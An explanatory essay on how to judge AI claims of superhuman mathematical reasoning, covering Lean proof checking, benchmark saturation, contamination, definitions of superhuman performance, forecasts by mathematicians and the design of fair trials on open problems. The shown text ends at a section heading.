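# Superhuman reasoning in AI: how to judge performance on open problems and new theorems

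## Conjectures, proofs and proof checkers

Researchers have long used mathematics to test how well AI systems reason, because it demands precise steps and a computer can often mark the result. Skuse, in *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*, starts the history in 2019 with a collection of machine-generated school questions. This was a benchmark, a fixed set of problems used to compare systems. As with nearly every benchmark since, examiners marked each system's answers by comparing them with reference answers, which were known in advance. In 2026 AI systems began to settle questions that no person had settled. These questions have no reference answers, so examiners must judge the proofs.

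### What mathematicians prove, and how they come to believe it

A theorem is a statement that someone has proved. A proof is an argument that starts from axioms and earlier theorems and reaches the statement in steps that each follow from what came before. A conjecture is a statement that someone has proposed as true but nobody has proved or disproved. "Open problem" is a broader term for any precisely stated question that the literature does not answer. It includes questions such as "how large can a set with this property be?", even if nobody has proposed an answer.

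The Erdős–Straus conjecture says that for every whole number n above 2, the fraction 4/n is the sum of three different fractions with 1 on top. For example, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. A computer can confirm the conjecture for many values of n, but this can't prove it, because there are infinitely many values to check. The conjecture was still open in August 2026, when Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* included it among 68 conjectures on which to test AI systems. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician famous for the many questions he left behind, posed or popularised all 68, and Thomas Bloom runs the website that collects his questions. A resolution is a proof of a conjecture or of its negation. For example, a single n for which no three such fractions work would disprove the Erdős–Straus conjecture. In principle, a conjecture can also be independent of the axioms, in which case neither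 proof exists.

Mathematicians rarely check a proof all the way down to the axioms. The author writes for experts and leaves out what they can fill in. Colleagues hear the argument in seminars and interrupt when a step seems weak. A journal editor then sends the paper to referees, who judge more than its correctness. First Proof, a project in which mathematicians give AI systems unpublished problems from their own research, copied this refereeing process for its second round. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, thirty referees read 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each, and weighed novelty, exposition and the accuracy of citations along with correctness. They could ask for revisions instead of rejecting a flawed proof.

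After a theorem is published, other people use it and teach it, and a mistake often comes to light only when a result that depends on it fails. They also simplify the proof and work out where it fits in existing theory. Mathematicians call this work digestion, and it is separate from establishing correctness. GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, resolved five of the 68 conjectures across all of Adamczewski and Bloom's attempts. A computer had verified all five proofs, but Adamczewski and Bloom regard them as undigested. To try to understand one of them, Bloom recast it in terms of lattices, which he found a more natural setting.

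### Finding an answer and checking it

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes more work than checking them. Someone who tries the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) fails 22 times before reaching 83, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. The gap grows very fast with the size of the number. If a number is the product of two 100-digit primes, the number of divisions needed to find them by trying primes in order has at least 97 digits, while multiplying the two primes by the school method takes 10,000 products of single digits. Better ways of factoring exist, but most of the gap remains.

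The person who multiplies the factors also does not need to trust the person who found them. The factors may have come from a calculation, a lucky guess or a machine that is wrong nine times out of ten, but multiplying them still shows whether they are correct.

Some open problems ask for a concrete object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that is hard to find but quick to test by computer. Most instead call for a proof of a general statement, as Adamczewski and Bloom point out. A program can confirm an object that someone has found, but if no such object exists, the program will keep rejecting candidates without showing why none exists.

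A proof in a fully formal language avoids both difficulties. Each step is small enough for a computer to check mechanically, so a general statement about infinitely many numbers comes with a finite text that serves the same purpose as the two factors. *Lean* (Subramanian, 2026), a set of notes from an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, introduces proof checkers in terms of certificates that an untrusted party supplies and a trusted one verifies.

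### Lean, Mathlib and the kernel

A proof assistant is software in which people write statements and proofs in a formal language and which checks them step by step. Van Doorn (2024), in *The internals of Lean*, sets it apart from a computer algebra system, whose computations are fast and "correct most of the time", and from an automated theorem prover, which looks for the proof itself. Lean is the proof assistant that matters most for recent AI work. Here is a complete Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

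```lean
theorem sum_of_evens (a b : ℕ) : ∃ k : ℕ, 2 * a + 2 * b = 2 * k := by
  use a + b
  ring
```

The first line names the theorem and states that for any natural numbers a and b there exists (∃) a natural number k such that 2a + 2b = 2k. The words after the last `:=` introduce the proof. The second line proposes a + b as the value of k, which leaves the equation 2a + 2b = 2(a + b) to prove. The third line finishes the proof by calling `ring`, a ready-made procedure for equations that follow from the ordinary rules of addition and multiplication. Programmers may prefer the explanation in LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems*, which treats a theorem as a function. Its inputs are a and b, the type of its output is the statement, and its body is the proof.

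Both `use` and `ring` come from Mathlib, the shared library of definitions and proved theorems for Lean, so a file with this proof must begin by importing it. If an argument for a research problem rests on a standard result that Mathlib lacks, whoever writes the proof must first prove that result in Lean, which can take more work than the new argument did.

Trust in a Lean proof rests on the kernel, a small core program that accepts or rejects each logical step. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that Lean runs the script, builds from it a proof object, which is an explicit record of the argument in the underlying logic, and passes that record to the kernel. A bug in `ring` therefore can't make a false theorem pass, because `ring` only helps to produce the record and the kernel would reject a faulty one. The guide *What is the kernel?* explains that the kernel is kept small and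 separate for trustworthiness. People can also export the record and run it through an independent checker such as Nanoda, which is written in another programming language.

The kernel cannot check whether the first line means what its author intended. Turning an ordinary mathematical statement or proof into Lean is called formalization, and a misformalization is a formal statement that differs in meaning from the question it was meant to express. This mistake is easy to make because some of Lean's conventions differ from ordinary mathematics. For convenience, Lean's developers chose to let 1/0 equal 0, and 0 − 1 also equals 0 in the natural numbers. Someone who forgets this when formalizing a question about differences may pose a different question, perhaps a trivial one, and the kernel will still accept a proof of it.

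### How an agent works on a problem

An agent is a language model inside a program that repeatedly runs the commands the model writes and returns the results to it. For the 68 Erdős conjectures, Adamczewski and Bloom gave each model a command line, a text editor, Lean with Mathlib, software for algebra and numerical experiments, and a tool that reported how much time and money remained. They also provided an offline copy of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 and earlier, because the agent had no internet access.

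The model then works in a loop. It drafts all or part of a proof and has Lean compile it. If the draft of the three-line proof above had proposed a instead of a + b, `ring` would have failed, and Lean would have returned an error message showing an unprovable equation that amounts to 2a + 2b = 2a. The model reads the message, changes the proposal and compiles again. On a research problem, it may also write a short program to test small cases before choosing an approach, or break the argument into lemmas and work on them separately. The loop ends when the checker accepts a proof or the budget runs out, which in this trial was $300 or 72 hours per conjecture.

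People did the same thing by hand not long before. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, a mathematician at UCLA, took an open problem in optimization theory to ChatGPT. He told Quanta Magazine (*The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*) that it kept producing wrong proofs with useful steps in them. He checked each one, kept the correct parts and put them into the next prompt, and after about twelve hours over three days he had a proof of a simplified version. "I had to play the role of the verifier," he said. When Lean is used to check the proofs instead, an agent can fail as often as the budget allows without taking up a mathematician's time.

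The loop may contribute more than what is added to it. In an earlier trial on conjectures about integer sequences, which Adamczewski and Bloom cite, neither the library of papers nor a more elaborate agent design improved accuracy over a basic agent with minimal tools. Spending more does seem to help. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures within the limit, at $218 and $247, and three more when the two researchers allowed further attempts and larger budgets. So when an agent stops without a proof, the safest conclusion is that it didn't find one with the money spent.

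### Why exams with known answers stopped separating the best systems

The early benchmarks were easy by later standards. In 2021 an OpenAI model scored 55% on GSM8K, a set of several thousand word problems, while children between nine and twelve scored 60%, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*. A little over two years after GSM8K's release, GPT-4 scored 92%. On MATH, a harder set from high-school competitions, the best scores rose from about 5% in 2021 to 94.8% in 2024, according to Skuse. Benchmarks like these are saturated. Every leading system gets nearly everything right, so the small differences between them have as much to do with luck and faulty questions as with ability.

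FrontierMath was an attempt to stay ahead of improving AI models. Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation, commissioned unpublished problems from mathematicians. In July 2025 it added a top level, Tier 4, for which professors and postdocs each turned some weeks of research into one question with an automatically checkable answer. The best score at launch was about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). (Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gives 6.3%, which would be three problems out of 48.) Fourteen months after the launch, the table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed a score of 97.6% for the model of that name. The model solved the one problem that no earlier system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

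Those two scores come from different problem sets. The tier began with 50 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch corrected 12 of them and removed 7 in June 2026, leaving 43. Two of the 43 are public, and 97.6% is consistent with 40 correct answers on the other 41. If a flawless system had lost the points for all 19 faulty problems, it would have scored only about 62% on the old set. The revision may well explain part of the gap between GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% on the old problems and the roughly 75% that The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports for GPT-5.5 on the new ones. It can't explain the rise to 38%, which happened before the revision. The scores within that rise are not fully comparable either, because Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that from November 2025 a model could process ten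 times as much text per problem.

A second worry is contamination, which occurs when a solution, or most of one, is in the literature or data that a system learned from or could search. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 private problems of the original Tier 4, with their solutions. If leaked solutions had driven the scores, OpenAI's models should have done better on those 28. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports the opposite for GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch held back. This is one model and a small number of problems, but it is some evidence that OpenAI's access to the solutions did not drive the score.

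So the rise looks real, and harder exams of the same kind would only put off the problem. Someone has to solve each question before it can go on the exam, so the exam can't test beyond what its authors know. Scoring also depends only on the final answer, which a system can reach by a numerical shortcut. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved, told 量子位 that earlier AI attempts had looked for such a shortcut, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own. On the Erdős conjectures, where only a full proof counts and none was known, Astra scored 3% and the four other models that Adamczewski and Bloom tested scored zero.

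### From the Olympiad to open problems

The public learned of most of the results below through announcements of success. Calculating a success rate would require a list of all the problems people gave the system, including those it failed to solve. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA who works with these systems, told Quanta Magazine about "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

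- July 2025: Experimental systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, in ordinary language and within the time limits, Skuse reports.
- October 2025: Ryu's sessions with ChatGPT led to a proof that a method for finding minima, which Yurii Nesterov published in 1983, always converges.
- November 2025: Tao and three colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that evolves computer programs, had slightly improved the best known solution on 23 of 67 problems, according to Quanta Magazine.
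- February 2026: AI systems solved roughly half of the ten research questions in the first round of First Proof.
- First half of 2026: GPT-5.4 Pro became the first model to solve a problem from Epoch's collection of unsolved research questions, one that Skuse ranks as moderately interesting.
- 20 May 2026: OpenAI announced that an AI system had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known question of Erdős's about points in the plane.
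- 19 July 2026: Levent Alpöge presented an explicit counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions and said, as Adamczewski and Bloom record, that he had found it using Claude Fable 5.
- 1 August 2026: OpenAI published AI results on ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, several of them Erdős's.
- September 2026: OpenAI released, along with GPT-6 Astra, a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 186 apart, where the previous bound was 240.
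- September 2026: OpenAI announced that an internal model had produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, the subject of one of the Millennium Prize Problems.
- 6 October 2026: OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same model, which Mint describes as solutions to several hundred more open problems.

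## What "superhuman" can mean when no human knows the answer

Most of these announcements report that a system answered a question no person had answered. People use "superhuman" to make several different claims about such a system, and evidence for one claim is often not evidence for another. The word's meaning is clearest in games.

### Beating every player on one scale

Chess skill can be measured without anyone knowing the best move, because the rules determine the result of each game and ratings based on many games place all players on one scale. In the Elo rating system, a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) points per game, which is about 0.91 for a 400-point lead. A program rated higher than every person is superhuman at chess, even if nobody understands its moves.

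In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) extend this idea to AI in general. They compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill and define superhuman performance as "outperforming 100% of humans". Their examples are the game-playing programs Stockfish and AlphaZero, and AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. They put Deep Blue and AlphaGo one level lower, among systems that outperform 99% of skilled adults. Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, but each lost a game in its match, which is a likely reason for the lower rating.

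A proof checker serves mathematics as the rules serve chess, because it can accept a proof that no person understands. But mathematics lacks a common scale for comparing people with AI systems, and the usual test sets can't supply one. Mathematicians collectively score 100% on an exam like FrontierMath, because each problem already has a human solution, and 0% on a list of open conjectures, because none does. The choice of problems is therefore why GPT-6 Astra, by this measure, did worse than mathematicians with 97.6% on FrontierMath's Tier 4 but better with 3% on the Erdős conjectures.

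"100% of humans" is also ambiguous. Suppose three specialists each score 9 out of 10 in their own field and 1 in each of the other two, while a system scores 6 in all three. The system's total of 18 beats each specialist's 11, but in every field a specialist outscores it. In March 2026, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who follows these systems closely, described something like this in The World's *AI is rapidly changing math, and mathematicians are defining their role* (2026). His rule of thumb was that AI tools can do what a world expert in a given area would find easy. That is very useful to a mathematician who isn't an expert in that area, but much less useful to one who is.

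Other definitions use different standards. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) compares a superintelligence with large groups of experts across virtually all domains, and so excludes AlphaGo and AlphaFold as too narrow. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) uses game theory: a superhuman system outperforms people in at least one game, people outperform it in none, and experts never judge its play below average. A report that a system has solved one problem is evidence only for the first condition, which is far weaker than the second. The paper also acknowledges that the word's meaning is unclear outside zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Mathematics isn't zero-sum, since two people who prove different theorems have both succeeded.

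*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues for dropping the comparison with people, because human intelligence is itself a collection of specialised abilities. It proposes measuring how quickly a system learns important new tasks instead. That speed would be worth knowing, but it doesn't help anyone judge an announcement that already compares a system with people.

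### Lessons from language benchmarks

Language researchers have already debated what counts as superhuman performance. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined benchmarks for natural language understanding (NLU) on which systems had outscored people. On SuperGLUE, a set of ten tasks, the best systems beat the human score on six. But the people had usually answered only a sample of the questions given to the systems, and on one yes-or-no task they answered 100, about 3% of the test. Workers on another task earned $3.60 an hour, which gave them little incentive to read carefully. Some of the answer keys also contained errors, such as marking "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false.

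Systems also got right answers for bad reasons. One question-answering model scored 76% on a popular test, but less than 2% on items where neither the question nor the answer had appeared in its training data. Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence of superhuman performance, but that without properly run comparisons, nobody could claim the opposite either.

In mathematics, a complete proof contains its own reasons, so a system can't easily be right for the wrong ones, although it may have copied the proof. Misformalized statements are the equivalent of faulty answer keys. The human baseline is less well documented than it was for language. SuperGLUE at least had named tasks, sample sizes and, for most tasks, pay rates. For an open problem, we usually know only that nobody has published a solution, not who tried, for how long or how hard. Declerck and colleagues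 recommend that benchmark builders document who the people were, train and pay them properly, and publish each person's answers, but hardly anyone could do this for past attempts on a conjecture.

The same question may test different things in a person and an AI system. Litt made this point in an interview with Epoch AI in January 2026. A person with limited knowledge who is working on a hard problem has to guess that some intermediate result might exist, then find or prove it, which takes a lot of reasoning. A model trained on the literature already has the result. Litt thought that anyone who scored as well on FrontierMath as the models of the time would probably be a very successful researcher, but the models weren't. Greg Burnham, who works on benchmarks at Epoch AI, had data consistent with this. Problem setters had rated each FrontierMath question for the background, length of work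 and creativity it required. A Google model did worse on questions rated higher for background and length of work, but its scores did not correlate with the creativity ratings.

### Five claims and the evidence each needs

People who call a system superhuman at mathematics may be making any of these claims:

| | Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system solved a problem that no person had solved. | A correct proof of the intended statement, a search for earlier solutions and a record of what people contributed. |
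| 2 | On a fixed set of problems, it solves more than the best experts do in equal time. | A trial in which both sides attempt the same problems under the same rules, and in which someone picks the problems before either side starts. |
| 3 | It matches the experts but works much faster, much more cheaply or across more fields. | Results of equal quality, and a full account of time and money that includes failed runs and the work of checking. |
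| 4 | It outproduces the whole profession on problems the profession cares about. | A list of such problems that mathematicians draw up in advance, and a count of what each side resolves in the same period. |
| 5 | It is better at everything mathematicians do, including posing questions and framing definitions. | A comparison for each of those activities, some of which take years to judge. |

A system can meet one of these and fail another. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that, among other things, no fifth power is the sum of four smaller ones. In 1966 a computer search by Lander and Parkin found that

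27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

Sixty years ago, a machine helped settle a question that had been open for nearly two centuries. The same program would have failed on almost any other problem, and nobody concluded that it was a better mathematician than Euler.

An AI system could have a price advantage over people without solving an open problem. Princeton's *How could a Superhuman AI mathematician come about?*, a talk abstract, describes a system that wrote proofs for competition-style problems at $20 to $30 each. That may be such an advantage if the proofs are as good as a strong contestant's.

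An AI system can also solve more problems than human experts by attempting more of them, even if it is less skilled. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3,000 experts each spend a year on one problem and one in ten succeeds, which gives 300 solutions. A system that solves one problem in a hundred would do much worse than the experts on the same problems, but if it is cheap enough to run on 100,000 problems, it produces 1,000 solutions.

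#### Running the direct trial

For a contest between a system and experts on a fixed set, *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) gives a formula for deciding whether a lead is more than luck. For each of n problems, subtract the experts' score from the system's to get a difference d. Then compute

m = mean(d) / (sd(d)/√n),

which is the average lead divided by its standard error. A value of 2 or more roughly corresponds to the usual 95% standard in statistics.

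This standard is difficult to meet on very hard problems. If a panel of experts had attempted the 68 Erdős conjectures and resolved none, Astra's lead of two would give an m of only about 1.4. A lead of five to zero would give 2.3, though the approximation behind the formula is poor with so few successes. A trial meant to show a real difference therefore needs either a great many hard problems or problems that both sides have a decent chance of solving.

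Giving the mathematician and the model equal time is also awkward. Willison (2025) quotes Litt's July 2025 remark that Olympiad contestants spend an average of 1.5 hours on a problem, while good research takes months or years. A 72-hour limit favors the model, because a mathematician may need longer than that to learn the background. Extending the limit to two years would suit the mathematician, but the model would be obsolete by the end.

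The comparison also depends on which tools the human experts can use. For self-driving cars, Morris and colleagues would rather compare the car with a driver who has modern safety aids than with one who has none. The equivalent for mathematics is an expert with a library, algebra software and perhaps an AI assistant. Litt told The World that even if AI tools come to do high-quality research on their own, he would expect people working with them to do better still. A system that beats unaided experts might lose to such a team, so anyone reporting a win should state which tools the experts had.

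#### Counting costs and output

Astra's two successes cost less than $250 each, but if each of the 66 failed runs used its full budget of $300, the total cost was about $10,000 per resolution, not counting the cost of having people prepare the statements and read the proofs. Litt and an opponent in a bet once agreed that it would cost about $100,000 to get a human mathematician to produce a paper for the *Annals of Mathematics*, the field's top journal. Comparing the two figures requires judging whether the resolutions are as good as an *Annals* paper.

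Counting manuscripts is a poor way to show that a system outproduces human mathematicians. OpenAI has withdrawn some of its 722 papers because of mistakes, according to CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’*, a mathematician's commentary from late November 2026. Even correct papers can have little value, and Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* points out that AI could generate hundreds of thousands of variations on a theorem that add very little to what people know.

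Vamsi Pritham Pingali, a mathematician at the Indian Institute of Science, made a stronger statement in October, telling The Indian Express that OpenAI's internal model had "solved entire research programmes" (*As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*). This is closer to the evidence needed to support the claim about output, because a research programme is by definition something a group of mathematicians cared about. But it is still one person's judgement after the event, and nobody has compared the model's results with what people achieved elsewhere in the same months.

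### Why one solved problem may show little

An open problem may have defeated generations of experts, or it may be a remark at the end of a paper that few people have read. Litt told Epoch AI that mathematicians specialise so narrowly that practically all problems are "attention-bottlenecked", and that for many of them perhaps ten people understand the terms in the statement. Such a problem needn't be hard. Burnham, who was then assembling Epoch AI's collection of unsolved problems, said the risk with the easiest ones was that they were open only because "the postdoc who wrote this paper was having a bad day".

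A problem's age and fame are unreliable guides to how much attention it has received. Litt and a colleague solved a problem that had been open for 40 years, but they didn't publish the solution in the *Annals* because in hindsight it wasn't that interesting. Serious people may avoid a famous problem, such as the Collatz conjecture about a simple rule for generating sequences of numbers, partly because it attracts cranks and they think the right techniques don't exist yet. Citations don't help much either, since a paper can cite work on a conjecture without trying to prove the conjecture.

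A solver also doesn't have to be better than everyone else to do something new. Litt said that he proves theorems that mathematicians much better than him overall probably couldn't have proved in the same time, because his approach is different. If solving a problem nobody had solved were enough to count as superhuman, every mathematician who has proved an original theorem would qualify.

#### A simple model of neglect

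A small calculation shows how much attention matters. It is an illustration with made-up starting values, and nobody has fitted it to data.

Let h be the rate at which people solve a particular problem, per expert-year of work on it. Nobody knows h in advance, so start with a spread of possible values: a Gamma(1, 10) distribution, which has density 10e^(−10h) and mean 1/10. This amounts to expecting one solution per ten expert-years. For a given h, the chance that experts fail for E years is e^(−hE). Multiplying this by the density gives something proportional to e^(−(10+E)h), which is a Gamma(1, 10 + E) distribution. After E expert-years without success, the expected rate is therefore

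1/(10 + E).

For a neglected problem with one expert-year behind it, this is 1/11. For a famous one with 500 expert-years, it is 1/510, about 46 times lower. Under the same model, the chance that people would solve the problem in the next y expert-years is y/(10 + E + y). With ten more expert-years, people would have a 48% chance of solving the neglected problem and about a 2% chance of solving the famous one.

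Under the model, 1,000 ordinary experts who each spent a year on a different neglected problem would solve about 83 of them. So if a company runs its system on 1,000 such problems and announces 80 solutions, it may have shown only that the system can do the work of many competent people. That would be valuable and might support a claim about speed or cost, but it would not show reasoning beyond human ability.

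The model leaves out a good deal:

- The real E is unknown, because people seldom publish failed attempts.
- The starting values matter a lot for neglected problems. With Gamma(1, 50) the two rates become 1/51 and 1/550, and the ratio falls from 46 to about 11.
- It treats h as constant, but a problem can become easier overnight. Litt began thinking about one problem in 2016 and solved it in 2024 with an ingredient that didn't exist until 2023.
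- It treats all expert-years as equal, although one year from the right specialist may be worth more than fifty from other people.
- It measures difficulty for people. A search that would take a person centuries may take a computer an afternoon.
- It allows for no problems that people can never solve, such as conjectures that are independent of the axioms.

There is also evidence against the idea that mathematics is full of easy problems that no one has looked at. If it were, Litt argued, people would often stumble on very short proofs of well-known conjectures, and they rarely do. He also warned against calling every problem easy once a machine has solved it, and suggested asking mathematicians beforehand which problems they consider hard.

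Some of the problems AI has solved clearly weren't neglected. Noga Alon of Princeton called the unit distance conjecture "arguably the best known problem" in discrete geometry, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. In the most extreme case, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture with consequences for how the primes are distributed. Pagel's *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026) describes the proof as a Lean archive of 17 million lines. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that the proof has passed several independent checks, but CNA's commentator expects mathematicians to take a while to be satisfied.

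If that proof is correct, neglect of the problem can't explain the success. One such result would be stronger evidence of ability than dozens of solutions to obscure questions. But it would still be only one problem, and a professional mathematician chose it and worked on it with the model.

### What mathematicians expect

Jacob Tsimerman made the boldest forecast at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia in July 2026, where he received a Fields Medal. His forecast covers everything mathematicians do. He told Understanding AI that "very shortly AI will become robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do". Freiberger and Thomas (2026), in *ICM 2026*, report that in his lecture a few days later he predicted this would happen within a few years and would include conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs.

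Tsimerman argues that sceptics keep having to revise their predictions. They said that a system that could talk would never do mathematics, and then that one that could solve contest problems would never do research. This is a good reason to distrust the next confident claim that AI will never do something, but it doesn't establish when AI will do it. Tsimerman was also about to join an AI company (OpenAI's safety team according to Understanding AI, Google DeepMind according to Freiberger and Thomas). Readers could see this as a conflict of interest or as a sign that he means what he says.

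Yu Deng of the University of Chicago, who received a Fields Medal at the same congress, called himself more optimistic. He expects mathematicians to supply new theories, ideas and frameworks while AI does "some of the technical details". As AI gets stronger, he added, mathematicians will "redefine what are technical details". There is some precedent for this, since many calculations that a laptop now does once counted as research. But his forecast is very hard to refute, because anything a machine learns to do can be called a technical detail afterwards. Deng could be right even if AI systems outproduced mathematicians on every problem the field now has. The forecast would be easier to test if it named a current task that will still need a person in, say, 2030.

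Litt did make a forecast of that kind, and his views have changed a lot since. In July 2025 he wrote that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. His bet with Tamay Besiroglu was on whether, by early 2030, an AI system could repeatedly write papers fit for the *Annals* without human help, at about $100,000 each. Litt gave this a 25% chance. In the January interview he said the open problems AI had solved so far were about as hard as the easier Olympiad questions. He predicted that AI would not solve a Millennium Prize Problem on its own within ten years, and that its abilities would stay uneven, leaving people with an advantage in some areas. In *The Month AI Conquered Math*, Alberto considers the Olympiad comparison obsolete by May.

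In August, Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes* reported that Litt had conceded a major bet about what AI could do, apparently this one. The article quotes him as saying that models still couldn't do certain kinds of high-quality research, but that this was "a matter of (not too much) time". His earlier view that people would keep an edge for many years therefore no longer represents his position. However, *The Mathematician’s Guide to AI* (Li and Litt, 2026), posted on 1 September, lists intuition, theory-building and finding the right questions among the things that models struggle with. Since January, people have claimed AI-assisted solutions to two of the Millennium problems. Mathematicians took part in at least the Riemann work, so it doesn't strictly contradict Litt's forecast about AI working alone, but few people who read the forecast in January would have expected it.

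Litt had also come to think that the bet measured the wrong thing. Some mathematicians write an *Annals* paper every year and he had written only one, yet in some areas he could do things they couldn't. Similarly, a system might pass the test without being better than people at mathematics as a whole.

Burnham complained to Understanding AI in the summer that mathematicians tend to comment on what AI can do now without asking where it is heading. He thought the evidence was consistent both with systems reaching a ceiling and never producing fundamentally new ideas, and with further training carrying them past it. The results since then have been remarkable. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, complains that whenever he was ready to write about the subject, something massive happened and delayed him again. But most of these results are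 proofs of statements that people had already written down, which both of Burnham's scenarios allow.

CNA's commentator, who has been a mathematician for 45 years, still sees a limit to what current models can do. His example is compressed sensing, the mathematics that lets an MRI machine build an image from far fewer scans. He believes that current models could have sped up its invention but would not have come up with the questions that led to it. Nobody can test this opinion by rerunning the case, but evidence against it could include the signs Litt told Epoch AI he was waiting for, such as an interesting new definition, a conjecture about a phenomenon nobody had noticed, or a technique with no precursor in the literature.

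## Choosing open problems and running a fair trial

Most of the evidence behind these forecasts comes from announcements, and few of the people who made them were running a controlled test. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay based on his lecture at the Philadelphia congress, Tao (2026) writes the disputed claim as a template: some AI tools will, at some expense and with some level of human supervision, accomplish some research-level tasks in some fields, with some success rate. Two people who disagree about AI may just be making different assumptions about what each "some" stands for. The organizers of a good trial specify these details before anyone sees the result.

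### Five faults in the evidence

Tao points out four faults in what companies and users have published, and Adamczewski and Bloom add a fifth:

1. They announce successes but not failures. OpenAI published ten results by an early version of GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. Noam Brown, a researcher there, said the company had also tried other major problems without success, as thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, records.
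2. They leave out costs. OpenAI said the computing needed to find those ten solutions would cost about $2,000 at its public prices, which doesn't count the problems that Astra failed to solve.
3. They don't make clear how much people helped. The users are often skilled mathematicians, and without their prompts nobody can tell how far they steered the search.
4. They don't establish how much of a solution was already in the literature.
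5. They don't compare models on the same problems. One of the ten August results was that non-sofic groups exist, which had been a central open question in group theory. According to thezvi, two models already on the market, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, have since proved it in ordinary chat sessions. They may have been able to do it all along, although knowing that a problem has a solution is a useful hint.

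OpenAI's October release did better on the first point. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the company posed 4,000 problems to its agents and claimed solutions to 372, or 9.3%. Only 127 of those solutions, or 3.2% of the 4,000 problems, came with machine-checkable code. The company hasn't said which problems its agents failed to solve, so an outsider can't judge how hard the list was or run another model on it.

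Adamczewski and Bloom's remedy is a fixed list of problems that several models attempt under the same published budget, with no human guidance. This deals with every fault except prior literature. They reduce its influence by using only open problems, which have no complete solution for a model to copy. But an examiner then has no reference answer to mark against. The two main ways around this are to ask for an object that a program can test or to ask for a formal proof.

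### Problems that ask for an object

#### The Jacobian conjecture

The counterexample that Levent Alpöge presented in July 2026 is a good example of an answer that requires no trust in whoever found it. The conjecture dates from 1939 and is about maps made of polynomials. Three polynomials in x, y and z together form a map that sends each point (x, y, z) to another point. Differentiating each polynomial with respect to each variable gives nine derivatives, which form a 3 × 3 table called the Jacobian matrix. Its determinant is also a polynomial in x, y and z.

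If a polynomial map has an inverse that also consists of polynomials, then by the chain rule the Jacobian determinants of the map and its inverse multiply to 1. Two polynomials can multiply to 1 only if both are constants, so the map's determinant must be a nonzero constant. The Jacobian conjecture is the converse, that every polynomial map with a nonzero constant determinant has a polynomial inverse. Mathematicians usually state it over the complex numbers and for any number of variables.

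Two simple maps show what a counterexample has to do. The first is

F(x, y, z) = (x + y², y + z², z).

The rows of its Jacobian matrix are (1, 2y, 0), (0, 1, 2z) and (0, 0, 1), so the determinant is 1. It does have an inverse, which sends (u, v, w) to (u − (v − w²)², v − w², w), so the conjecture holds for this map. The second is

G(x, y, z) = (x², y, z).

The map sends both (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0), so it can't have an inverse. But its Jacobian determinant is 2x, which isn't constant, so the conjecture doesn't apply.

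A counterexample must have a constant determinant, like F, and send two different points to the same image, like G. A computer algebra program can check both properties quickly. It computes the nine derivatives, expands the determinant and confirms that every coefficient except the constant term is zero. If the three polynomials have degree at most d, the determinant has at most 3d(3d − 1)(3d − 2)/6 coefficients, which is 4,060 when d is 10. The program then substitutes the two points and confirms that their images are equal. The arithmetic is exact, and anyone with the map can repeat it.

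A counterexample in three variables also disproves the conjecture in every higher dimension, because the map can be extended with extra variables that it leaves unchanged. It does not settle the two-variable case. We also cannot tell from it how many attempts came before, what they cost or what Alpöge contributed. Having an object to check settles whether the answer is correct, but it does not remove the other faults on the list.

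#### HorizonMath

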